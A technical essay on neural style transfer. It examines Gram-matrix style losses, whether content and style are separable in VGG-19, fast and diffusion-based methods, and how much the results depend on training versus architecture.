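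Σᵢⱼ Ĝᵢⱼ² = Σᵢⱼ Σₖₘ F̂ᵢₖF̂ⱼₖF̂ᵢₘF̂ⱼₘ = Σₖₘ (Σᵢ F̂ᵢₖF̂ᵢₘ)² = Σₖₘ (fₖ·fₘ)².

The second step works because, for any two positions k and m, the sum over i and the sum over j are the same number. The other terms of the squared difference work out in the same way, so

Eₗ = 1/(4N²M²) · Σₖₘ [(fₖ·fₘ)² + (sₖ·sₘ)² − 2(fₖ·sₘ)²].

Apart from the factor 1/(4N²), this is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of samples. It adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. The kernel, the function that scores the similarity of two samples, is (x·y)² here. Matching Gram matrices therefore makes two distributions of local features more similar.

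The kernel determines which differences between the distributions count. With (x·y)², only the averages of products xᵢxⱼ do. A simpler kernel, x·y, compares nothing but the channel averages. Each misses something that the other detects:

| Activations in image 1 | Activations in image 2 | Channel averages | Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2, 0, 0, 0 | A = 1, 1, 1, 1 | different (0.5 and 1) | same (4) |
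| A = 1, 0, 1, 0; B = 0, 1, 0, 1 | A = 1, 0, 1, 0; B = 1, 0, 1, 0 | same (0.5 each) | different (G_AB is 0 and 2) |

In the first row, the Gram matrix is the same for one strong response as for four weak ones. In the second row, the averages are the same whether two patterns never coincide or always do.

Li and colleagues tried both kernels for style transfer, along with a Gaussian kernel, which can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, and a loss that matches only each channel's mean and standard deviation. All four produced satisfactory pictures. Weighting style more heavily made the differences easier to see. In the deeper layers, for example, the linear kernel gave thick strokes and the Gram version gave finer-grained textures. Li and colleagues concluded that products of channels are "not a must". They judged the pictures by eye, but their conclusion agrees with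 the 2015 finding that 1,024 channel averages gave interesting textures.

Averages do well even though they carry no information about which patterns occur together, probably in part because a deeper layer already has single channels for many combinations of patterns. The unit that responded to dark followed by light has an average output of 2/3 for the stripes and 1/3 for the two halves, so its average alone separates them. The products add combinations for which the network has no channel.

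The squared kernel also discards sign, since (x·y)² is the same for x and −x. This does no harm in VGG-19, where rectification removes negative activations. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) reports that style transfer works much worse on a version of VGG-19 with batch normalization, which shifts each channel to an average of zero. The paper suggests that the loss of sign is a major reason.

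Zhao and Simoncelli took the Gram matrices of two textures and searched for images that matched values in between. The results were mostly patchworks, with one texture in some places and the other elsewhere. A Gram matrix divided by the number of positions is an average over positions, so an image that is half bark and half grass has, apart from the seams, exactly the values halfway between the two. An even blend therefore need not have a lower loss than a patchwork. When they used their own 512 statistics instead, they got uniform textures with intermediate features. Those statistics are also sums over positions, so a patchwork should come close to matching them too. Averaging over positions explains why a patchwork is a solution, but not why one search settles on it and the other doesn't.

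### What people see

Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2017), in *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features closely matches texture appearance for humans*, tested whether observers could tell synthesized textures from the originals. They compared the Gram model with Portilla and Simoncelli's older model and with a version of the Gram model that also matches the power spectrum, as Liu and Gousseau had proposed. According to Laube and colleagues' summary, observers couldn't tell the difference for many textures, even when looking straight at the images. Those textures are metamers for people and, approximately, for the matched layers. The late-stage metamers of Feather and colleagues, by contrast, looked like noise to people.

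The two results are consistent because the texture model matches early layers along with deeper ones, and the early layers rule out noise. Discarding position also does little harm to textures, since people don't keep track of where each pebble lies either. *Beyond Bouma's window*, a study of why clutter makes objects hard to recognize, applied the method to pictures in which people have to judge a tiny sideways offset between two lines. The offset was hardly visible in the synthesized versions. The texture model wasn't designed for such images, but they show where discarding position begins to matter to a viewer.

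An experiment with indistinguishable textures tests only what nearly equal Gram matrices mean. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) examined what larger distances mean. They used 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 classes with words such as "striped", "blotchy" and "woven". For five layers in each of 12 networks, they computed every image's Gram matrix, clustered the images into 47 groups by the distance between their matrices, and measured how much an image's group reveals about its class.

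A perfect match would give about 5.5 bits. The figure tended to rise with depth but never exceeded about 2.7 bits, which is like narrowing 47 possible classes down to seven. It also did not correlate significantly with how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition (correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.03), though a test on 12 networks could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

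The Gram matrices may still contain the missing information despite the low figure. Plain distance gives every difference between entries equal weight, while a trained classifier could learn to give the informative ones more. The classes also depend on words, and two fabrics that are both called striped can look very different. The experiment does show that one can't treat the distance between two Gram matrices as a measure of how different two textures look to people.

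### Classifying without positions

Gatys and colleagues computed the Gram matrix of every ImageNet training photograph at a given layer and trained a linear classifier to predict the object class from its entries. Accuracy rose with depth. At pool5, the last layer before the fully connected ones, the correct class was among the classifier's top five predictions for 87.7% of the validation images, compared with 88.6% for the complete VGG-19.

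They explain the small gap by noting that a convolutional layer responds to a shifted object with shifted activations, and that the label doesn't depend on where the object is, so the class should be readable without the positions. Consistent with this, Lin and Maji (2015) found in *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Texture Representations* that their classifier built on Gram-type features did better on ImageNet without randomly shifted training images than corresponding networks did with them.

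Two further points make the result less surprising. First, the theoretical receptive field at pool5 is 268 pixels wide, more than the whole image, so a single unit can respond to an arrangement such as two eyes above a nose. Discarding the unit's position leaves that arrangement intact. Second, the Gram matrix loses very little of this layer. With 512 channels and only 7 × 7 = 49 positions, pool5 has 25,088 activations, and the formula for degrees of freedom gives 23,912 for its Gram matrix, a loss of less than 5%. Discarding position has a much larger effect at conv1_1, where the Gram matrix reduces 3.2 million activations to 2,080 numbers.

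The classifier also has considerable capacity. With 131,328 inputs and 1,000 classes, it needs about 131 million weights, slightly more than the 124 million in the three fully connected layers it replaces. Its inputs are products of activations, which adds a non-linear step. The experiment shows that the class can be recovered from pool5 without a map of positions, but it does not show that VGG-19 itself classifies this way.

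Texture statistics don't discard position completely. A yellow box near the bottom left corner of one source image also appeared towards that corner in the synthesized textures, which a position-free description shouldn't allow. When Gatys and colleagues inspected the feature maps, they found channels, at least from conv3_1 onwards, that are strongly active only along the edges of the map. They suspect the cause is the zeros that VGG-19 adds around each map before a convolution, since a filter can learn to detect them.

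Such a channel brings position back into the Gram matrix. If one channel is active only along one edge of the image and another responds to yellow, their shared entry is large only when something yellow lies near that edge. The pool5 classifier could also have used such entries, though they probably help little for photographs with the object near the middle. Removing the outermost positions from each map before computing the Gram matrix would be a simple test of this, provided the edge signal hasn't already spread inwards through later layers.

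## How style transfer combines content and style

Feature inversion gives an image the layout of a photograph, and matching Gram matrices gives it the texture of a painting. Style transfer runs both searches on the same image. With p for the photograph, a for the painting and x for the new image, Gatys and colleagues minimize

L(x) = α · L_content(x, p) + β · L_style(x, a),

where α and β set the weight of each loss.

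The program passes the photograph through VGG-19 once and stores its activations at conv4_2. It does the same with the painting, but stores the Gram matrices of conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1, which each have a weight of 1/5 in the style loss. Starting from white noise, it then computes the content and style losses for the current image at each step and uses the gradient of their weighted sum to adjust the pixels. As in the texture model, the network uses average pooling instead of max pooling.

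The 2015 paper shows the riverfront in Tübingen in the manner of five paintings. The ratio of content weight to style weight, α/β, was 1/1,000 for the Turner, the van Gogh and the Munch, and 1/10,000 for the Picasso and the Kandinsky. The two losses have different scales, so these ratios don't show how much more style counted than content. The published style loss divides by the size of each layer, while the content loss is a plain sum over all activations, about 2.1 million at conv4_2 for an image 512 pixels wide. Doubling the width of the image roughly quadruples the content loss and leaves the style loss about the same, so the same α/β gives the photograph more weight. Other programs divide the content loss by the number of activations, which makes ratios from different papers hard to compare.

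For the 2016 conference version, Gatys and colleagues chose the ratio separately for most of the paintings, between 1/2,000 and 1/200. They also reported that they first resized the painting to match the photograph and used the L-BFGS optimizer, which estimates how the loss curves from the gradients of recent steps. Generating a picture about 512 pixels wide took up to an hour. Starting from the photograph or the painting instead of noise biased the result somewhat towards that picture's layout but otherwise changed little, so the losses determine most of the image's appearance.

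### Changing the layers and the weights

Gatys and colleagues matched the style of Kandinsky's *Composition VII* using first conv1_1 alone, then conv1_1 and conv2_1, and so on up to all five style layers, keeping the layers' total weight constant. With more layers, the structures copied from the painting became larger and more complex, and the picture looked smoother and more continuous. They attribute this to wider receptive fields and more complex features. Both increase with depth in VGG-19, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

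Gatys et al. also varied α/β, the ratio of content weight to style weight, from 1/10,000 to 1/10 in the 2016 version of their paper. At the low end, the result is a texture made from the painting, with hardly any trace of the photograph. At the high end, the photograph is clear but takes on little of the painting's style.

This smooth transition says less about the network than it may seem to. Suppose both losses read one and the same activation, and the photograph calls for a value of 5 and the painting for a value of 1. Minimizing α(x − 5)² + β(x − 1)² gives

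x = (5α + β)/(α + β),

which is 4.2 for α/β = 4, 3 for α/β = 1 and 1.8 for α/β = 1/4. The result slides smoothly from one target to the other although there is only one quantity to control. The pictures from the middle of the range are more informative. They show a recognizable riverfront made of van Gogh's swirls, whereas a compromise like the one in the example would show a faded average of two pictures.

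A third comparison, new in 2016, varies the layer used to match content. Gatys and colleagues used a painting by Lyonel Feininger as the style, set α/β to 1/1,000, and matched the photograph once at conv2_2 and once at conv4_2. The conv2_2 version kept much of the photograph's fine detail, and the painting's texture seemed merely blended over it. In the conv4_2 version, edges and colours changed to suit the painting while the scene remained recognizable.

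This is expected from the single-layer reconstructions, since an image that matches a photograph at conv2_2 is almost identical to it, which leaves little room for brushstrokes. However, conv2_2 has four times as many activations as conv4_2, and the content loss sums over all of them. With the same α/β, the photograph may therefore have had more weight in the first picture, which could explain part of the difference. Repeating the conv2_2 version with several smaller values of α would show how much.

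### Are content and style separable?

According to Gatys and colleagues, their key finding is that the network's representations of content and style are "separable", or "well separable" in the 2016 version. They mean that one can manipulate the two independently to produce new, meaningful images. In both versions, they acknowledge that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled", because usually no image matches both targets perfectly.

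The structure of VGG-19 shows where content and style conflict. Each layer takes input only from the one before, so everything after conv4_2 depends on conv4_2 alone. If the new image matched the photograph exactly at conv4_2, its Gram matrix at conv5_1 would also match the photograph's, whatever the painting. The image can take on the painting's statistics without losing some of its match with the photograph only in the four earlier style layers, and only by changing things that conv4_2 discards or barely responds to. If the content layer is moved down to conv2_2, this is possible only in conv1_1 and conv2_1.

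Both losses also depend on how strongly each channel responds. If a single channel has activations 3, 0, 0, 1 for the photograph, its Gram matrix has one entry, 9 + 1 = 10. If the painting's entry is 40, the activations closest to the photograph's that match it are 6, 0, 0, 2. This raises the content loss from zero to ½(3² + 1²) = 5 but preserves the layout, since the first position is still three times as active as the last.

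The example has one channel and no separate units for content and style. The style loss depends on the overall strength of the four numbers, while the content loss depends on both that strength and their pattern across positions. Arithmetic alone makes it possible to change the strength of any list of numbers while roughly keeping its pattern. Doing this to the raw brightness values of a photograph makes the picture lighter or darker. The network adds channels, some of which respond to things like strokes and swirls, so changing their overall strength changes the picture's style as well as its brightness.

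It would take more to show that the network has two separate codes. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) gives one precise standard for a network g that generates an image from a content code c and a style code s. A small change in c and a small change in s must alter the image in perpendicular directions:

(∂g/∂c)ᵀ (∂g/∂s) = 0.

The paper proves that, under this condition and if the generated images also match the real ones statistically in each domain, one can recover both codes up to an invertible transformation. The method has to impose the condition during training. VGG-19's training didn't impose it, and Gatys and colleagues didn't look for anything similar in the network. A comparable test would be to find directions in a layer that change the layout but not the texture, and others that do the reverse.

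The style description also contains some content. A Gram matrix records any shape that fits inside a receptive field, which at conv5_1 is almost a third of the width of a 512-pixel image. Gatys and colleagues note that one can't render a picture in the style of *The Starry Night* without adding structures that look like its stars. It is hard to say whether the stars in that painting are style or content.

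Matching more complete statistics of the activations also reproduces more of the painting's content. *Style is a Distribution of Features* replaced the Gram matrices with a loss that compares the whole distribution of activations, still without regard to position. From the third layer onwards, this loss captured brushstrokes, swirls, stars and dark spires better than the Gram matrices did. At the fifth layer, it nearly recreated the painting's global structure. Features at that depth cover such large, overlapping patches that a complete list of them almost determines how they fit together. The Gram matrix can therefore seem to describe style alone partly because it summarizes the features only roughly.

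Gatys and colleagues suggest that the separation comes from learning to recognize objects, which requires ignoring changes in appearance that leave an object's identity the same. This may explain why an image's conv4_2 activations can stay similar when its brushwork changes. It explains the style representation less well, because most of the style layers are early ones that have discarded very little. In those layers, the experimenter, not the network, removes the layout by summing over positions.

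### Networks that transfer style in one pass

Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, replaced the optimization with a second network that takes a photograph and outputs a stylized version. Training adjusts this network's weights to lower the same kind of combined loss, measured with the fixed network VGG-16. Each painting needs its own stylizing network, which takes about four hours to train on 80,000 photographs.

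With Picasso's *The Muse* as the style, the network reached about the same loss on 50 new photographs as 50 to 100 steps of optimization. It took 0.015 seconds for an image 256 pixels wide, while 500 steps of optimization took almost 16 seconds. A fixed set of learned filters can therefore produce a low loss for photographs in general, without a long search for a particular arrangement of pixels in each one.

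Johnson and colleagues also noticed that people on a beach stayed recognizable while the background did not, because it was so warped, and that a cat's face was clearer than its body. They suggest that VGG-16 has features for people and animals because its training photographs contained them, so preserving the network's features preserves people and animals. That would mean "content" is whatever the classifier has learned to detect. But they took the content loss from relu2_2, where a unit covers a patch only 14 pixels across, too small to cover most of a face in a 512-pixel image. Their explanation would fit a deeper layer better. At relu2_2, strong local contrast in faces and figures seems at least as likely a cause.

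Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, made one network work for any painting. It computes the activations of both pictures at relu4_1 of VGG-19, that is, conv4_1 after rectification. For each channel, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over all positions, it then replaces the photograph's activation c at every position with

σ_painting · (c − μ_photo)/σ_photo + μ_painting.

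If a channel's activations are 1, 3, 1, 3 for the photograph (mean 2, standard deviation 1) and the painting's activations in that channel have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the adjusted activations are 3, 7, 3, 7. A decoder trained on about 80,000 photographs and as many paintings turns these back into an image. Its losses measure how closely the output's activations match the adjusted ones, and how closely their means and standard deviations match the painting's in four layers.

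The decoder receives only 512 means and 512 standard deviations from the painting, whereas the Gram matrices in the original method have about 306,000 different entries. Huang and Belongie trained the decoder with the simpler statistics but found that a Gram loss gave similar results, consistent with what Li and colleagues had found by optimization. The pictures from Huang and Belongie's method were often competitive with those from the slower original method, though some were slightly worse. So a large part of what people accept as a painting's style lies in how active each channel is on average and how much it varies.

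The products of different channels seem to matter more for plain textures. When *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016) kept only the diagonal of the Gram matrix, distinct parts of objects in the texture blended together. In style transfer the photograph already determines what goes next to what, which may be why cruder statistics are enough.

The simpler statistics also distinguish images that have different channel averages but the same Gram matrix. *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses* (2017) traces this ambiguity to the matrix's diagonal. Divided by the number of positions, each diagonal entry equals μ² + σ², so different combinations of a channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ can produce the same value.

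Huang and Belongie also gave the decoder the complete activations of both pictures side by side. The contours of objects in the painting then appeared in the output, and the content loss stopped falling, although the style loss was low. This is some of the most direct evidence that the network does not already encode content and style separately, because the painting's activations at relu4_1 contain both its layout and its texture, and the decoder didn't learn to separate them. When the program passed on only the means and standard deviations of the painting's activations, the painting's layout was removed before decoding.

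Another check is to use the same picture as both photograph and painting, which should give that picture back. Kerdreux, Thiry and Kerdreux (2020), in *Interactive Neural Style Transfer with Artists*, did this repeatedly, feeding each output in again. Optimization settled on an image that it no longer changed. The one-pass methods drifted until nothing of the original remained, and Huang and Belongie's version became, in their words, "increasingly clownish".

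Neither outcome is much evidence about whether content and style can be separated. For optimization, the original image has zero content loss and zero style loss, no matter how entangled the two are. In Huang and Belongie's formula, the content and style statistics are identical, so they cancel and leave the activations unchanged. The drift must therefore come from small decoder errors that add up.

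### What "style" leaves out

In art history, style usually means what the works of a painter, school or period have in common. Geller, Bartho and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical image properties predict aesthetic ratings in abstract paintings*, point out that in style transfer the word means the perceptual texture of a single work. Gatys and colleagues recognised this difference and listed brushstrokes, colours, dominant shapes, composition and choice of subject as possible parts of a style. Their method can capture the first three as far as they fit inside a receptive field. It leaves out composition because the Gram matrix discards position, and it deliberately takes the subject from the photograph.

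Jeremiah Johnson (2016), in *Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style*, measured how much Gram matrices reveal about style in the art historian's sense. He used 76,449 paintings with 70 style labels and computed the Gram matrices at the first layer of each VGG-19 block. (The number of entries he gives shows that he left out the diagonal.) A type of classifier called a random forest, trained on one layer at a time, found the right label for this share of the test paintings:

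| Layer | Correct |
|---|---|
| relu1_1 | 27.8% |
| relu2_1 | 29.0% |
| relu3_1 | 33.5% |
| relu4_1 | 9.8% |
| relu5_1 | 10.2% |

With 70 labels, 33.5% is far above random guessing. It also beats the 27.5% from a convolutional network that Johnson trained from scratch, but not the 37.0% from a larger network first trained to classify ImageNet images. He concluded that the algorithm doesn't quite capture the art-historical definition of style. The deep layers' low scores may be due more to the classifier than to the layers, since those layers describe each painting with about 131,000 numbers and he had fewer than 70,000 paintings to train on.

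*A Style-Aware Content Loss for Real-time HD Style Transfer* (Sanakoyeu, Kotovenko and colleagues, 2018) reports two tests of whether generated pictures resemble a painter's work. In the first, a network trained to recognize 624 artists classified 5,400 pictures from each style transfer method, in the styles of 18 artists. In the second, three art historians looked at groups of pictures made by seven methods and chose the one that best and most realistically reflected the style.

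| Pictures | Network names the intended artist | Art historians' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gatys and colleagues | 14.7% | 17.8% |
| Huang and Belongie | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Sanakoyeu and colleagues | 39.3% | 49.5% |
| Real paintings | 61.6% | not tested |
| Unaltered photographs | 0.2% | not tested |

The original method clearly transfers something that identifies the artist, since unaltered photographs almost never pass the test, but far less than a real painting contains. Part of that gap comes from subject matter rather than brushwork, because a network trained on real paintings can recognize an artist by favourite subjects that the photograph doesn't show. The numbers also depend heavily on the choice of artists or settings. *Rethinking Style Transfer* (2021) used the same kind of test with eight styles and reports 38.9% for the method of Gatys and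 colleagues, against 68.7% for real paintings. People who were shown small sections mistook those from the Gatys method for real paintings only 13.9% of the time.

Sanakoyeu and colleagues trained their own network on many related paintings per style, while the three older methods in the table learned from one painting at a time. Giving the older methods more paintings didn't help. Averaging van Gogh's Gram matrices produced an over-smoothed picture, probably because the average doesn't match the textures of any one canvas. Sanakoyeu and colleagues also object to a fixed content loss. They argue that Cubism disregards surface texture while Pointillism keeps some of it, so the content to preserve depends on the style. If they are right, no single layer of VGG-19 can supply the content for every painter.

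The most informative comparison pairs a photograph with a painting of the same view. Kerdreux and colleagues collected such pairs for the cathedrals of Paris and Rouen and used the painting itself as the style image, so each method received the statistics of the image it was meant to produce. With one of Monet's views of Rouen, the original method turned the blue sky into a halo of sunlight. Monet had put the warm colours on the stone, but a Gram matrix summed over the whole canvas doesn't record which objects the colours belong to. *Deep Painterly Harmonization* (2018), which pastes new objects into paintings, reported that the same method produced results containing textures from the background sky, and gave the same explanation. Kerdreux and colleagues judged their examples by eye, but they add that painters who saw outputs based on their own work often didn't recognize their practice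 in them.

Abstract paintings avoid this problem because they depict nothing that the brushwork could follow. Geller and colleagues transferred the styles of 25 abstract paintings onto 150 patterns of coloured noise and measured properties such as colour, complexity and the variety of edge directions. Many of these properties carried over, and so did people's preferences among the originals. The study used a later method without Gram matrices, so the result supports the general idea of style as texture more than it supports the 2015 loss function.

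### Style in diffusion models

Many recent systems use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. Their self-attention layers let each position in the image gather information from all the others. Every position has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The layer compares a position's query with all the keys and returns an average of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query best.

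For style transfer, *StyleID++* (2026) describes the common approach of keeping the queries Q of the photograph and substituting the keys K and values V of the painting:

output = softmax(Q_photo · K_paintingᵀ / √d) · V_painting,

where d is the length of each query. Suppose a position in the photograph's sky scores 2 against the painting's sky and 0 against its houses. With one position of each, softmax gives weights of 88% and 12%, so the sky receives mostly sky paint. This addresses the failure with Monet's cathedral, because which part of the painting supplies the brushwork now depends on what is in the photograph.

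*SPG* (2025) calls these keys and values "the style representation", but they contain much more than style because they come from every position in the painting. *TRACE* (2026) therefore tries to separate content and style directions inside the model, and tests for leaked subject matter using reference pictures that share a style but show different subjects. *StyleID++* addresses another kind of leak, which arises because newer diffusion models encode position. A positional preference learned within single images carries over to pairs of pictures whose coordinates are unrelated. Both problems resemble the leak of contours into Huang and Belongie's output when the decoder received the painting's full activations.

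Other systems define style through language. *RegionRoute* (2026) takes a phrase such as "pixel-art style" from the prompt and uses the model's attention layers to find where the model applies that style in the image. *StyleProtect* (2025) compared the 16 layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5 that connect text and image, and found that some, particularly in the middle, respond more strongly to style words than to content words. This is closer to a separation of style and content between layers than anything in the 2015 experiments, but these layers may still carry content. *AIComposer* (2025) claims that a linear operation can separate style from content in the features of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. In these systems, "style" means roughly what people write in captions, which can include a school or a period as well as a texture.

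Gram matrices are still used, though seldom as the whole definition of style. *MTADiffusion* (2025) trains a diffusion model to fill in missing parts of pictures, with a Gram loss on VGG features to keep the style consistent. *CoCoDiff* (2026) transfers style with a diffusion model that establishes the structure of the content before adding detailed style. Its appendix still describes the Gram matrix as the most effective description of style among the kinds of covariance it considers, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which simpler statistics did about as well. The survey *Style Transfer* (2025) presents Gram matrices and channel statistics as interchangeable losses, and notes that channel statistics take less computation because the amount grows with the number of channels rather than with its square.

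Some researchers now use Gram matrices only to describe pictures. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) treats weather as a kind of style and recognizes it from Gram matrices. One of the paper's models computes local matrices because a single matrix for the whole image discards the spatial arrangement.

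## How much comes from training and how much from architecture

Gatys and colleagues suggested that VGG-19 can separate content from style because it learned to recognize objects. One way to test this is to run the same procedure on the same architecture with random weights. If the untrained network produces much the same picture, the picture is poor evidence about what the trained network learned. Some of what the pictures show must come from the architecture, since receptive fields widen with depth regardless of the weights.

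A failure with random weights is harder to interpret, because the random layers may lack the necessary information or the optimizer may not have found a matching image.

### Textures from random filters

When Gatys and colleagues gave their texture model random weights in 2015, it failed, and they concluded that learned filters were crucial. A year later, Gatys and Bethge co-wrote *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, which reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its best model had 1,024 random filters in eight sizes, from 3 to 55 pixels wide. The model did especially well on brick walls and grids, where the trained VGG-19 is weak. Random filters also did at least as well as filters derived from ImageNet patches. A later version, *What does it take to generate natural textures?*, concludes that texture synthesis doesn't require depth, pooling or training.

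He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, kept all the layers of VGG-19 but used random weights. They found the resulting textures almost indistinguishable from the trained network's, though the trained network did slightly better on neatly arranged patterns. Style transfer results were also comparable, though the trained network produced slightly smoother lines.

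However, their weights weren't purely random, because for each layer they drew several sets and kept the one that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. Du (2020), in *How Much Deep Learning does Neural Style Transfer Really Need?*, calls this a weak form of training and compares trained weights with purely random ones in the same program. The random weights worked almost as well, but training did contribute something. When Du replaced each trained weight with one of two values, depending on whether it was above its layer's average, the result was visibly better than with the same two values assigned at random.

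| Experiment | Untrained network | Change to the basic method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatys and colleagues | VGG-19 architecture | none described | textures fail |
| *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* | one layer, 1,024 filters | loss multiplied by 10 million | textures often rival trained VGG-19 |
| He and colleagues | VGG-19 architecture, selected weights | influence of layers equalized | textures and style transfer nearly as good |
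| Du | first five convolutional layers of VGG-19 | range of weights tuned by eye | style transfer almost as good |

Du's test covers only five shallow layers, the deepest of which is conv3_1, with a receptive field of 24 pixels. Du also dropped the content loss and started from the photograph, so the layout came from the starting image.

### The size of the numbers

Both papers from 2016 suspect that the failure in 2015 came from the optimization. Some arithmetic shows how that could happen. If a layer's weights have mean zero and standard deviation s, and the layer reads C channels through 3 × 3 filters, then on average

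mean squared activation after the layer = ½ · 9C · s² · mean squared activation before it.

The ½ accounts for rectification, which removes the negative half of the sums. He and colleagues used s = 0.015, so a layer with 64 input channels shrinks activations to about 25% of their previous strength, and a layer with 512 shrinks them to 72%. Multiplying these factors through VGG-19, ignoring pooling, gives activations at conv5_1 that are about 6,600 times weaker than those at conv1_1. The style loss depends on the fourth power of the activations, so conv5_1 would contribute about 2 × 10¹⁵ times less than conv1_1.

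Without a correction, the deep layers have no influence, and the total loss may be so small that the optimizer stops at once, leaving the white noise it started from. He and colleagues described this outcome in 2015 and avoided it by dividing each layer's loss by a measure of its effect on the pixels. The single-layer study multiplied its loss by 10 million to prevent such early stopping.

Du's results fit this account. The best continuous distribution was uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, for which the formula gives a factor of 98% in a layer with 64 inputs. The spread of 0.015 did worse in Du's program, which had no per-layer correction. It isn't certain that scale caused the original failure, since nobody seems to have rerun that exact network with a rescaled loss. But several untrained networks have since produced good textures, so learned filters can't be essential.

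### Why one layer doesn't need learned filters

For a single layer without rectification, the filters matter surprisingly little. An 11 × 11 patch in three colours has 363 values. Write them as a list u(p) for position p, and let the rows of W be 363 filters. The activations are Wu(p), and the Gram matrix is

G = W K Wᵀ, where K = Σₚ u(p)u(p)ᵀ.

K depends only on the image. Random filters are almost certainly linearly independent, so W has an inverse, and two images have the same G exactly when they have the same K. Any other 363 linearly independent filters, learned or random, would impose the same condition.

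*On Random Weights for Texture Generation in One Layer CNNs* (Mongia, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proves that, with enough filters as large as the image, the Gram matrix fixes the amplitude of each frequency in the image but not its phase. Infinitely many images therefore share the same Gram matrix.

Rectification changes this. For one-dimensional signals, Mongia and colleagues show that with enough random filters, usually only the original and its shifted copies match exactly. This may help explain a weakness of the random-filter textures, which vary less from sample to sample than those from VGG-19. The proof requires filters as long as the signal, and possibly a huge number of them, so it doesn't directly cover small filters. A simple count still suggests that few other images would match, because the Gram matrix of 1,024 channels has 524,800 different entries, while an image 256 pixels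 wide has about 197,000 colour values. Some of the model's success with brick walls may therefore come from partly copying the original.

For some grid textures, the random filters also produced images with a lower VGG-19 loss than those found by minimizing that loss directly. In those cases gradient descent failed to find a better-matching image that existed, so VGG-19's difficulty with regular patterns doesn't come only from what its Gram matrices leave out.

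### An untrained network as an image prior

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, used random weights for a different purpose. They left the network under study alone and let an untrained convolutional network draw the image. This generator f receives fixed noise z, and the search adjusts its weights θ instead of the pixels. For feature inversion it minimizes

‖Φ(f_θ(z)) − Φ(x₀)‖²,

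where Φ(x₀) stands for the photograph's activations, as before. The generator has about two million weights and can eventually reproduce almost any image, including noise. But it fits a photograph much faster than it fits noise or a photograph with scrambled pixels, so stopping early favours natural-looking images.

The linear model of feature inversion may explain why speed can act as a prior. In that model, a short search recovers the patterns the layer responds to strongly and barely changes those it responds to weakly. Similarly, changes in the generator's weights would affect smooth patterns strongly and noise only weakly.

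The preference for photographs doesn't require learned filters that span neighbouring pixels. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) describes a simpler generator whose adjustable filters are all one pixel wide. The smoothness of its output presumably comes from the fixed steps that enlarge the feature maps.

When Ulyanov and colleagues inverted AlexNet this way, the images were much clearer than with a smoothness penalty, especially at fc6 and fc7. AlexNet was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prior. Unlike a trained decoder, the generator was not trained on other photographs, so it can't have learned that grass is usually green. Du objects that fitting the generator to a picture is itself a kind of training, but this hardly matters for inversion because the generator gets information about the photograph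 only through the activations under study. The generator's bias toward natural-looking structure can still make a layer's encoding look tidier than it is.

### A grid from AlexNet

Architecture can also introduce artifacts. When Gatys and colleagues tried a network very similar to AlexNet, a faint grid covered the textures. They attributed the grid to the network's larger receptive fields and strides.

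Counting the first-layer filter positions that cover each pixel supports this. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time. In each direction, most pixels fall under three filter positions, but every fourth pixel falls under only two. In two dimensions, a pixel therefore receives gradient from nine, six or four positions, in a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels. VGG-19's first filters are 3 pixels wide and move one pixel at a time, so nine positions cover every pixel away from the border. The grid therefore comes from how AlexNet samples the image rather than from a learned feature.

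### Why ResNets transfer style badly

ResNets classify photographs better than VGG-19 but give much worse results in ordinary style transfer. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, traced the problem to residual connections, which add a block's input to its output:

Fₗ = max(0, R(Fₗ₋₁) + Fₗ₋₁).

Here R is the output of the block's own convolutions. To isolate the cause, Wang and colleagues compared networks with random weights. Removing the residual connections from ResNet-50 greatly improved its pictures. Smaller filters, simpler blocks and max pooling brought the results even closer to those of VGG-19. When they added residual connections to this VGG-like network, the improvement disappeared. They judged the pictures by eye, but the effect appeared both when they removed the connections and when they added them, so it is hard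 to attribute it to anything else.

Their explanation starts from the fact that Fₗ₋₁ is never negative. A strong activation persists into the next block unless R cancels it, and a positive R makes it grow. Suppressing it in one channel may also raise the activation in another. In the deeper layers, a few very strong activations then stand out among many weak ones and dominate the style loss, so the search matches only a few of the painting's patterns.

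As a remedy, Wang and colleagues apply a softmax to all the activations of a layer before computing the losses:

σ(Fᵢₖ) = exp(Fᵢₖ) / Σ exp(Fₘₙ), summed over all channels m and positions n.

The network itself stays the same. They then showed pairs of pictures to online workers, 30 for each comparison, and asked which looked more like the style image. The table gives the share of choices that went to the smoothed version:

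| Network | Trained, against the same network unsmoothed | Untrained, against the same network unsmoothed | Trained, against ordinary VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 84.3% | 66.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 67.7% | 94.6% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 65.3% | 89.3% | 65.3% |
| VGG-19 | 51.7% | 55.7% | 51.7% |

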